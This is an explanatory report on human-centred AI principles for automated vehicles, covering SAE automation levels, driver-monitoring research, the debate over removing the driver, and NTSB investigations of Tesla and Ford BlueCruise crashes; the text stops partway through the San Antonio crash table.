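# Human-Centred AI Principles and the Accident Record of Automated Vehicles

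## Levels of automation and the people involved

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck in which software does some or all of the driving. Some need a driver who watches the road the whole time, while others carry passengers around cities with nobody at the wheel. Both kinds crash, and after a crash the vehicle's designers must decide whether the redesign should give people a better role in the driving or remove them from it.

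Human-centred AI is a design approach that starts from human abilities, limits and responsibility. It aims to combine high automation with human control. Applying it to cars requires first identifying who must act in an emergency, because that person differs from one vehicle to the next.

### Three cars and six levels

Engineers and regulators mostly use a scale from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels according to who does which part of the driving. Driving here means steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn, but not choosing the destination.

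| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share the work | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person in the car or at a remote post, on request | Set conditions |
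| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

A car with automatic emergency braking and no other automation is at Level 0. The feature brakes only when a collision is imminent, so the driver's job stays the same. The person at the wheel watches the road, acts if the feature fails to brake, and is legally the driver.

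BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, steers a Mustang Mach-E and maintains its speed and following distance. In one mode, the driver can take their hands off the wheel. The driver must still watch the road, because the software cannot recognise some events, and must step in immediately when the system goes wrong, even if no alarm has sounded. The person supervising the system is also legally the driver. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla's support page for its Level 2 system, states that owners are responsible for speed and control at all times, whether the system is on or off.

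A driverless taxi works at Level 4. Software does all the driving within set conditions and must bring the car to a safe stop if a part breaks. In one of SAE International's examples, the car turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. The people on board are passengers and do not need to watch or respond to anything.

The law is less settled on who drives the taxi. SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal, and warns that words such as "driver" can mean something different in a statute. In the United States, the states write most of those statutes. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the automated driving system the operator under traffic rules, even when the owner is not in the car.

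Level 3 falls between the Ford's level of automation and the taxi's. The person in the driver's seat may look away from the road but must take over when the system signals them to, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal.

Manufacturers assign these levels themselves, according to what they intend the feature to do, and no test can confirm them. A driverless taxi prototype with a test driver on board is therefore still Level 4, and someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still formally the person ready to take over. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can pass through several levels in a single trip. In a crash report, the level indicates the role the manufacturer expected a person to play, not what the person actually did. SAE International explicitly rejects treating the levels as a ranking in which Level 4 is "better"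 than Level 2.

### From sensor to steering wheel

Suppose a car approaches roadworks where cones close the right-hand lane and a worker stands beside them. The software has to complete four steps many times a second.

1. Sensing. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record what is around the car. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the US market in driverless rides, combines lidar with detailed three-dimensional maps. Tesla relies on cameras. Low sun, darkness or dirt can spoil the recording, and a parked truck can hide the worker altogether.
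2. Classifying. Neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from large numbers of examples, label the shapes as cones, a person, a lane line. The label can be wrong in either direction. If the software treats an empty bag as a solid object, the car stops for nothing. If it treats a solid object as a bag, the car hits it.
3. Predicting. The software estimates where each thing will be over the next few seconds. It may have labelled the worker correctly and still expect someone who is about to step backwards into the road to stand still.
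4. Planning. The software picks a path and a speed, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. Even with good information it can pick badly, for instance by following the painted lane into the closed area, or by stopping dead in fast traffic.

Early mistakes carry into later steps, so if the software misses the cones, it will not plan around the closed lane. The steps are also harder to separate in some recent cars than on paper, because developers train one large network to go from camera images to a driving path. Tesla's manual chapter, also titled *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes cameras on all sides of the car feeding a model of the surroundings, which neural networks use to guide the car to its destination. After a crash, an engineer may struggle to find where in such a system the error began.

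In a car with partial automation, the driver is meant to make up for all of this. If the driver misses a hazard, emergency braking may not prevent a crash. The NTSB investigated two collisions of Fords running BlueCruise and concluded that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness was likely more than the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026).

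### Limits, takeovers and help from a distance

The operational design domain is the set of conditions a manufacturer designs a system to work in, including road types, speeds, weather, light and places. It can be very narrow. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

Safety depends on who keeps the car inside those limits. At Levels 3 and 4 the system must do it, and must not engage anywhere else. At Level 2 the driver decides whether the conditions are suitable. Drivers can use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on any type of road, but the company's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists narrow roads with oncoming cars, construction zones and complex intersections as places where the driver may have to intervene. In those places, the design does not help a driver who has not read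 the list or has forgotten it.

A regulator can also narrow the conditions. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into active construction zones. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order covered only California, but Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

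A takeover is the driver's resumption of control from the automation. At Level 3 the system normally requests it, although the person should also react to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. At Level 2 the driver may have to notice that something is wrong without any request from the system. SAE International explains the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can hear and react to without having monitored it beforehand. A Level 3 user likewise has to be able to notice a request, while a Level 2 driver has to keep watching for problems, often for hours, even when the car seems to be driving well.

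For that reason, manufacturers fit driver monitoring systems to check whether the driver is attentive. Some measure force on the steering wheel, which shows that a hand is there but gives little indication of where the driver is looking. Others use a camera to track the eyes and head, but these have gaps too. The NTSB found that a brief glance at the road was enough to restart the distraction timer in Ford's system, and that the system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

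Driverless taxis have no driver to monitor, but people still support them remotely. In remote assistance, a person answers the vehicle's questions or suggests a path while the software goes on driving. The assistant might look through the cameras, see that the object in the lane is an empty bag, and clear the car to proceed. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes in real time from a distance. SAE International does not count remote driving as automation, and it defines a system that sometimes needs a remote person to rescue it from a failure as Level 3, regardless of how the company markets it.

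Companies may use both. Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders that staff remotely drive the company's Cybercab taxis when they get stuck, according to a CNBC story summarised by the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI in *Self-driving & robotaxis*. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside could drive it.

### The people a design must reckon with

The people who depend on an automated car need different things from it, and some of them never chose to deal with it:

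- The supervising driver has to know what the system is doing, what it cannot do, and that the job of watching has not gone away.
- The passenger in a driverless taxi has no driving duties but may want to stop the car, get out, or reach a human being.
- The remote assistant works from camera images and whatever else the vehicle sends, and has to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly.
- The pedestrian has to guess what the car will do next, with no driver's face to look at. Cyclists and people in other cars are in much the same position. In the two BlueCruise crashes all three people who died were in the vehicles that the Fords hit or pushed into others, and both Ford drivers had minor injuries.
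- The emergency crew has to direct the car, get past it or make it safe. Police officers use gestures, loudspeakers and rolling roadblocks, and a car has to respond to all of them. Potter mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break.

A change that helps one of these people may not help another. For example, a better camera pointed at the driver does not help a firefighter.

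### Who investigates, who regulates and who rates

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes in depth, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. After the BlueCruise crashes, it addressed recommendations to Ford, the Department of Transportation and the regulator.

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets federal safety standards for new vehicles, investigates defects and can require recalls. Under its 2021 Standing General Order, since amended, companies must report certain crashes of automated and partly automated vehicles. The NTSB thinks these data are probably incomplete, partly because manufacturers learn of crashes late and by different routes.

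The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an insurer-funded research institute that tests vehicles and publishes ratings. It has no legal powers, but it has influence because buyers read its ratings and manufacturers want good ones. The NTSB cites the driver-monitoring test protocols of the IIHS and the European New Car Assessment Programme as evidence that the United States needs its own standard.

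State agencies matter as well. California's DMV issues the permits that driverless cars need in that state, and it licenses car makers and dealers.

### What is on the road in late 2026

Ordinary buyers are most likely to encounter partial automation, and Tesla has dropped the best-known name for it, Autopilot, in the United States and Canada. Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which holds the car in its lane. CBT News reported that Tesla stopped including Autosteer as standard on new cars in both countries from 22 January 2026. Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States* lists the alternative, a subscription to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), at $99 a month. Without the subscription, a new Tesla has adaptive cruise control, which is Level 1. A customer who wants only lane-keeping on the motorway now has to subscribe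 to a system that also handles city streets.

Autopilot came with every Tesla built between April 2019 and January 2026, so the name will keep turning up in crash reports for years.

In December 2025 California's DMV found that Tesla had broken state law by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in misleading ways. Tesla's website had promised trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", in cars that could not drive without supervision. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving", and it dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing in time to avoid a 30-day suspension of its licences, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla's instructions still label the button that starts Full Self-Driving "Start Self-Driving". SAE International advises against the term "self-driving"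 because people use it both for cars with no driver and for cars that do only part of the driving.

Waymo has the widest coverage of any driverless taxi service. In reports a day apart in November 2026, Aguilar Prieto counted 13 operating areas and Potter counted 15 metropolitan areas. Tesla began its own taxi service in 2025 with supervisors on board. By early November 2026 it offered rides without safety staff in seven cities in Texas and Florida. The Chinese technology report *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (IT之家, 2026) lists them as Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Most of these cars are ordinary Model Ys. Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the Cybercab runs only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on 10 December. In Las Vegas, Uber and the Hyundai-backed company Motional removed the safety drivers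 from their taxis at the start of December, according to a Bloomberg report that AIAIAI.FYI summarised.

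## What human-centred AI principles require of a vehicle

Process plants and airliners relied on people to watch over automation long before cars did. The main argument for human-centred design comes from there.

### The job left over for people

The classic statement is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which describes designers who automate as much as they can because they think operators are unreliable. Those designers also make mistakes, and somebody has to deal with the results. They leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate, and these hard tasks can become harder once the easy ones are automated.

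Automation leaves operators to watch it and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. After a long time only watching, even an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Yet taking over demands more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. The operator also needs to understand what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to work this out, whereas a driver on a motorway may have a few seconds.

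Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking for a hand on the steering wheel has a similar weakness, because a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road.

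Some of the paper's remedies keep people involved. For example, operators could run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Automation should also fail obviously, because a control system can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a lane-keeping system steadily corrected for a soft tyre, the driver wouldn't notice the problem until the system could no longer compensate.

For failures that develop within seconds, however, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Many road emergencies develop this quickly, so the founding paper of human-centred automation supports automating the decisions that must be made fastest, as well as giving drivers regular practice.

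### High automation with high control

Engineers long treated automation and human control as a trade-off. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels along a single line, from full human control to full automation. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the SAE levels for cars repeat this mistake. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, so that a design can score high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, while the user frames the picture and can tap the screen to correct the focus.

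His examples from cars fall in different parts of the diagram:

| Feature or car | Automation | Human control | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags, anti-lock brakes | High | Low | A person could not act fast enough |
| Automatic transmission, skid control on normal highways | High | Low | The task is predictable and well understood |
| A car from 1980 | Modest | High | The driver does most of the work |
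| A self-driving car from 2020 | High | Inadequate | People lack suitable controls for cases such as snow, roadworks and police directions |
| Shneiderman's goal for 2040 | High | High | People direct a car that automates most of the work |

Both automation and human control can be excessive. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which depended on a single sensor and did not appear in the pilots' manual. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple lock would prevent. Shneiderman approves of a breath-test device that stops a drunk driver from starting the car, even though it takes away some control.

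The diagram is harder to apply to partial automation. A driver using BlueCruise can override it at any moment, which looks like high control, but a driver who has stopped watching will not override it in time. Even anti-lock brakes are hard to place on the diagram. Shneiderman puts them under low human control but praises them for helping drivers keep traction. Both descriptions make sense, because "control" can mean deciding what the brakes do in the next tenth of a second or getting the car to go where the driver wants. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control. Without them, nobody can show that a particular car scores high on both axes.

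A vehicle can be under human control without having a steering wheel. Lift passengers, for example, choose a floor, see the lift's progress and leave the rest to the machinery, while firefighters have an override. Shneiderman also imagines regional centres that would supervise thousands of cars, much as air-traffic controllers supervise aircraft. A driverless taxi could meet his standard if its passengers, remote staff and emergency crews had working controls.

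### Seven principles for sharing the driving

Lex Fridman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keeps the driver in the car. In *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2018), Fridman rejects the common view that driving is easy, that people are bad at it and that people and automation do not mix. The paper sets out seven principles:

1. Shared autonomy. Keep the driver in the loop, and replace the SAE levels with a single distinction between shared and full autonomy.
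2. Learning from data. Collect unusual cases from every part of the car and keep improving the software with them.
3. Human sensing. Track the driver's glances, mental load, activity, and hand and body position.
4. Shared perception and control. Use the car's view of the road to inform the driver, especially about what the system cannot do.
5. Deep personalisation. Adapt each car to its own driver.
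6. Imperfect by design. Communicate the system's flaws instead of concentrating on removing them.
7. System-level experience. Optimise the whole drive for safety and enjoyment, rather than one component at a time.

Fridman then rates 15 technologies by how well they must work before widespread use. For full autonomy, 11 of them must be "exceptional", including road perception, mapping and planning. For shared autonomy, the same 11 need only be "good", so engineers can leave the rarest 1% of situations unsolved. But shared autonomy requires the other four to be exceptional: sensing the driver, communicating and collaborating with them, and personalisation.

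A prototype car put this into practice. It estimated the driver's glances, mental load and activity 30 times a second and combined them with the view outside into a single risk estimate. This estimate rose when a driver kept glancing at a phone, and also when a pedestrian appeared while the software was driving. A display showed the driver how the software perceived the world, which Fridman found more effective than warnings.

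According to Fridman, the choice between the two approaches depends on whether perfect driving is harder to achieve than perfect management of a person's trust and attention. He considers this "far from a close case" and backs shared autonomy. But imperfect road perception is acceptable only if the driver reliably catches what it misses. A camera can detect that a driver has looked away, but it cannot make the driver brake, and the paper has no crash data showing that drivers would. The BlueCruise crashes are a reason to doubt it, because the NTSB found that the drivers' overreliance on the automation contributed to them.

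Personalisation is also in tension with the other principles. Fridman notes the usual objection, that people form correct expectations of a car when it behaves consistently. A car that keeps adapting may be harder to predict, and one that learns from a driver who follows other cars too closely could learn to do the same.

### Who can answer for what the car does

Meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons and mainly concerns moral responsibility. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) explains how these conditions draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's earlier theory of when people are morally responsible for their actions.

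Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. For a car, these range from moral reasons, such as obeying traffic rules, to getting home, overtaking and, at the lowest level, steering. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) gives the example of a driver who wants to change lanes smoothly. The car meets this requirement if the driver considers the lane change smooth.

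People's reasons can conflict. The driver may be late for work while a cyclist ahead needs space, and a car that responded only to the driver's reasons would squeeze past. Designers have to decide whose reasons count and which come first.

Tracing requires at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for how it behaves. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) notes that this person could be the driver, a designer or someone in a control centre. A driverless taxi can therefore meet the condition, and having a driver supervise the car may not be enough if that driver does not understand the system.

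The law may also hold a person responsible who could not realistically have acted in time. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. At 65 mph, a car covers about 58 metres in 2 seconds and about 750 metres in 26. If a hazard appeared 100 metres ahead, it would be fair to blame a driver who needed 2 seconds to resume control, but hard to justify blaming one who needed 26.

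Calvert and colleagues call one result of this a culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. People may also be unable to explain a system's actions to each other, or to get an explanation from a public agency that relied on the system. There is another gap when designers and users do not recognise their duties.

Governments can arrange control in several ways. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists a licensed driver at the wheel, a safety driver who can override the software, and a licensed remote operator. It also describes control by design, in which testing, permits and data recorders replace much of what a person at the controls would do.

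Measuring any of this is still difficult. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes tracking and tracing as high-level design requirements and points out that nobody had yet specified the general system properties that would put them into practice. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) still found no direct method for judging whether drivers and automation work together in a way that supports such control. The study used a driving simulator and combined data on driving behaviour with questionnaires.

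Tracking may also depend on how engineers build the software. *CARE Drive* (2026) cites earlier work that wrote human reasons into driving systems made of separate modules. A single network that turns camera images into steering commands has no obvious place to write them, so engineers may have to test its behaviour instead.

### From principles to product requirements

In *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2023) try to turn the philosophy of human-centred AI into engineering requirements. They consolidate earlier lists into eight principles: transparency, human control, ethical alignment, user experience, human-led collaboration, safety, accountability and sustainability. Each principle leads to guidelines for a field such as driving, and each guideline leads to requirements that a project team can measure.

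The worked example is a car that shares the driving with a person. The car explains its decisions ("changing lanes to avoid a slow-moving vehicle"), shows how confident it is, and lets the driver approve, reject or change them. Sensors track the driver's eyes and grip, and the car may take full control if the driver is distracted.

That last requirement calls for a different kind of car, because software that can safely take over from a distracted driver has to handle any situation on the road, including the rare cases that Fridman hoped to leave to people. It is also in tension with the rule that humans are the final controllers. Xu and colleagues also state that cars up to Level 4 need a human driver to take part, which contradicts SAE International's definition of Level 4. They drew their requirements from published research and discussions with industry experts, not from crashes, and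 they describe the findings as preliminary.

Xu and colleagues' most useful addition is their argument that a good relationship between one driver and one car cannot make traffic safe unless the design also covers pedestrians, other vehicles and the road system. They also want a driver, an operations centre or a traffic command centre to be able to take over if a car loses control.

Shneiderman does not want designers to think of computers as teammates. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, accepts that the comparison could lead to a loss of human control, but keeps the idea of collaboration as long as people lead and have the final say. In a car, this disagreement matters when the driver and the software would act differently. If the human always took priority, a confused driver could override a correct emergency stop.

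In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The Commission's Joint Research Centre applied them to automated vehicles in 2021.

Most of these overlap with Xu's principles, but fairness and privacy raise further questions about crashes. A pedestrian detector that missed children more often than adults would be unfair as well as unsafe. Privacy can conflict with safety, because a camera that tracks the driver's eyes also records the driver's face.

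### The case for removing the driver

Google once planned to leave the driver in charge. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes a trial that began in autumn 2012, when the project was still part of Google. Employees commuted in Lexus cars that could drive themselves in a single freeway lane. Although they had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew that cameras were recording them, one turned round at 65 mph to look for a laptop in the back seat.

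John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, later gave more detail in a speech reported in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*. Volunteers texted, put on make-up and used laptops, and the company ended the trial after one fell asleep. Krafcik concluded that the better a driver-assistance system gets, the more likely people are to trust it too much. In 2013 the company committed to cars that need no driver.

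Better software may not make a car safer if its driver becomes less attentive, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one mistake in 20. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. Engineers improve the software until it makes a dangerous mistake only once every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and now misses half of them. One mistake still goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles.

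Warnings may come too late to help. Waymo cites a government study in which some people needed up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control, during which a car at highway speed travels more than a quarter of a mile. Even then, a driver who has just looked up may not understand the traffic well enough to choose the right action. A car that needs no driver avoids the handover and can carry people who cannot drive. According to The Autopian, Waymo's researchers have since reported that its cars have far fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do.

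The trial is good evidence that people stop watching, but weaker evidence that no design could keep them watching. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and neither account gives rates of inattention or compares crashes. Also, neither describes an alert that sounded when a volunteer looked away, or steering that kept the volunteer involved.

Removing people can also create new problems. Calvert and colleagues describe a review of 100 shipping accidents that found ships without crews would probably run aground less often. But the consequences of a grounding or a fire would probably be worse, because nobody would be on board to respond. Passengers in a driverless taxi may also need help.

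### What the 94% figure measures

Supporters of driverless cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page summary of a survey of 5,470 US crashes from 2005 to 2007. Investigators went to the scene and normally assigned each crash one "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events. They attributed it to the driver in 94% of crashes, and to the vehicle, the environment and unknown reasons in about 2% each.

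According to the summary, the critical reason should not be read as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. For example, a driver on worn tyres might enter a badly lit bend too fast and slide off the road. The survey records only one critical reason per crash, and here it would probably be speed, although new tyres or better lighting might have prevented the crash. The survey's investigators also inspected vehicles mainly from the outside, so they could easily have missed hidden faults.

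Officials repeated the figure without the caveat. Vice reported that NHTSA's website said "94% of serious crashes are due to human error" and based the promise of automated vehicles on that claim. Elaine Chao, then US Transportation Secretary, applied the figure to fatal crashes, according to Popular Science, although the survey covered a much wider range of crashes. In Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called the continued use of the figure "dangerous". Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) recounts that NHTSA removed it within days of her criticism.

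The same survey is more useful when researchers ask which mistakes a machine would avoid. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (IIHS, 2020) re-examined more than 5,000 of its case files, assuming that every vehicle drove itself with perfect sensors and no malfunctions. Better perception alone would have prevented 23% of the crashes. Another 10% involved drivers who were drunk, drugged, ill or asleep. The remaining two-thirds could still happen if the cars took the same risks as people.

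An industry group replied that the share rises to 72% if automated cars also obey speed limits and traffic laws, as Fudzilla reported. The gap between a third and 72% depends largely on how companies program the cars. Decisions such as speeding and illegal manoeuvres contributed to about 40% of the crashes in the sample. IIHS therefore wants designers to put safety ahead of riders' preferences. This is another example of the tracking problem, because the car should sometimes disregard a passenger's reasons for hurrying.

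None of these percentages includes new kinds of crash that automation might introduce. A survey of crashes also does not record how often attentive drivers prevented one. Even if people make the last mistake in most crashes, it may be hard to build a machine that drives more safely than they do.

### Six requirements and how to test them

Together, the six requirements below cover how a car should be designed according to these texts, though no single author lists all six. Each comes with a prediction about accidents, which assumes that the vehicles, roads and drivers being compared are similar.

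A company that wants to remove the driver can accept the last four principles. The first two apply only when a person drives or supervises, and people who argue for removing the driver predict that those two principles will never work well enough.

1. Engage the driver. Bainbridge's operators lost their skill and their picture of the process because they had nothing to do. Engagement by design means building the automation so that driving with it keeps the driver involved, for example by letting the driver adjust the steering without switching the system off. Cars built this way should have fewer crashes, and in particular fewer in which the driver did nothing before the impact. If drivers who share the steering react no sooner and crash just as often, the requirement has failed. Drivers who have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and still do not brake, would be especially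 strong evidence against it.

2. Monitor attention. This follows from the limits of human vigilance and from Fridman's demand for exceptional driver sensing. Cars that track the eyes should crash less often than cars that only feel for a hand on the wheel, and long glances away should become rarer. It would count against the requirement if glances became shorter while crashes stayed the same. Drivers might also learn to look up just often enough to keep the alarm quiet, or come to rely on the alarm to tell them when to look.

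3. Make limits plain. The 737 MAX pilots did not know about the software that was acting on their aircraft. Bainbridge's rule that automation should fail obviously and Fridman's display of the system's flaws both address this problem. Clear names, instructions and displays should reduce crashes in situations that a system handles badly. But if drivers who can describe the limits correctly crash there as often as those who cannot, knowledge is not what they lack.

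4. Restrict use to suitable conditions. Shneiderman's interlocks prevent a mistake instead of warning about it. Applied to cars, the software should refuse to start outside its operational design domain and should hand over or stop safely before leaving it. Crashes outside the domain should then almost disappear, and total crashes should fall too. The requirement would look mistaken if most crashes happened well inside the domain, or if drivers locked out of the system crashed more often when driving by hand.

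5. Keep a person able to intervene and answerable. This combines tracing with Xu's demand for human authority. In a supervised car the driver must have enough time and information to act. For a driverless taxi the duty falls on remote staff and on the company, which must also be able to explain a crash and correct its cause. Timely intervention should prevent some crashes and limit the harm from others, and clear responsibility should make repeats less common. Evidence that most crashes develop faster than anyone could act would undermine the first prediction, as would crashes that the intervention itself caused. If companies with a clearly responsible person repeated their failures as often as others, that would undermine the second.

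6. Design for people outside the car. Tracking covers their reasons too, and Xu and colleagues include them in the system that designers must make safe. A car that pedestrians can read, that other drivers can anticipate and that responds to police directions should injure fewer people outside it and obstruct fewer emergency crews. No change in those injuries after such a redesign would count against the requirement. So would a trade-off in which pedestrians gained but sudden, cautious braking led to more collisions from behind.

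## Investigations of crashes under driver supervision

The six requirements lead to predictions about how drivers and cars should behave in the seconds before a crash, and investigators can sometimes recover data from those seconds from a car's computers. The NTSB has published the most detailed accounts of crashes involving cars with a supervising driver. After four Tesla crashes between 2016 and 2019, it asked manufacturers to check drivers' attention more effectively and to limit where partial automation works. The two Fords that crashed in 2024 already had better attention checks and limits on where the automation worked.

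### What a case report can show

The NTSB investigates to prevent further crashes, not to assign blame. US law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages over the crash. The manufacturer usually takes part, and Ford was a formal party to both BlueCruise investigations, alongside the police. The work has five main steps:

1. Recover the evidence. Investigators examine the vehicles and the road, speak to witnesses where they can, and download what the cars recorded.
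2. Rule out causes. In San Antonio these included the weather, the road and the mechanical condition of the Ford.
3. Reconstruct the sequence, and judge whether an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.
4. State the probable cause and anything that contributed to it.
5. Recommend changes, then grade each response as acceptable or unacceptable.

Investigators needed Ford's own tools and one from a supplier to read some of the data. Without Ford's help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have established whether BlueCruise was on.

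A report of this kind can show how a particular crash happened, but not how often such crashes happen. The Philadelphia investigation began after a state police officer asked an NTSB investigator whether the agency had experience with BlueCruise, and cases chosen this way are not a representative sample. Nobody knows how many other drivers looked at the same screen for as long without crashing. Crash counts, such as NHTSA's analysis of 956 Autopilot crashes, are better evidence of frequency, although they also have gaps.

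### Four Tesla crashes

All four of these cars had partial automation switched on.

| Crash | What the car hit | What the driver was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | An articulated lorry | Applied detectable force to the steering wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of Autopilot use |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | A stationary fire engine | Did not respond to an obvious hazard |
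| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | A crash attenuator, which is a roadside cushion that absorbs impacts | Playing a game on a phone |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | An articulated lorry | Did not respond to an obvious hazard |

The vehicles struck large objects, and the automation did not prevent any of the collisions. The NTSB found in every case that the driver was inattentive or distracted because they relied too much on the automation. In Williston, Culver City and Delray Beach, it inferred this from the driver's failure to respond to a hazard that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. That inference is reasonable, but it reveals little about what the driver was thinking or looking at.

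The NTSB made its main recommendations after the Williston and Mountain View crashes. In 2017 it asked six manufacturers to build in safeguards that would stop drivers from using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for. It asked the government to define what data these cars should record in a crash. It also asked manufacturers to find a better way to detect whether a driver was engaged, since Autopilot inferred this from force on the steering wheel. In Williston, the system detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, about 1% of the time Autopilot was on.

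After Mountain View, the NTSB repeated the request for better detection of driver engagement to six manufacturers that still relied on steering force alone. Five have since given responses it considers acceptable. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate Tesla's system for defects, develop performance standards for driver monitoring with SAE International, and then make them compulsory. Tesla did not recall Autopilot over driver engagement until December 2023.

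Ford did not sell partial automation at the time, so the NTSB did not send it these requests. But Ford launched BlueCruise with a camera that tracked the driver's eyes and a hands-free mode that worked only on approved roads. The two crashes in 2024 therefore give some indication of how effective those remedies are.

### San Antonio: looking up without seeing

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 in San Antonio with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit. A Honda CR-V was stationary in the same lane. The Ford hit it without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died.

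The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped. Its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for presuming intoxication, which may have been the reason.

The Ford driver had a fair chance of seeing the Honda. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, had come upon the Honda about 5 to 15 seconds earlier and changed lanes to avoid it.

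The Ford driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He had owned the car since it was new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and the NTSB concluded that he was familiar with BlueCruise.

The Ford had warned its driver to look at the road, with a chime and a message, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each warning came after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds without a break. The table shows where he looked in the last 5 seconds. The distances are calculated from the Ford's speed at impact, because its speed had barely changed.

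| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Duration | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 seconds | 167 metres |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 120 metres |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 seconds | 107 metres |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 53 metres |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 second | 40 metres |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 seconds | 7 metres |
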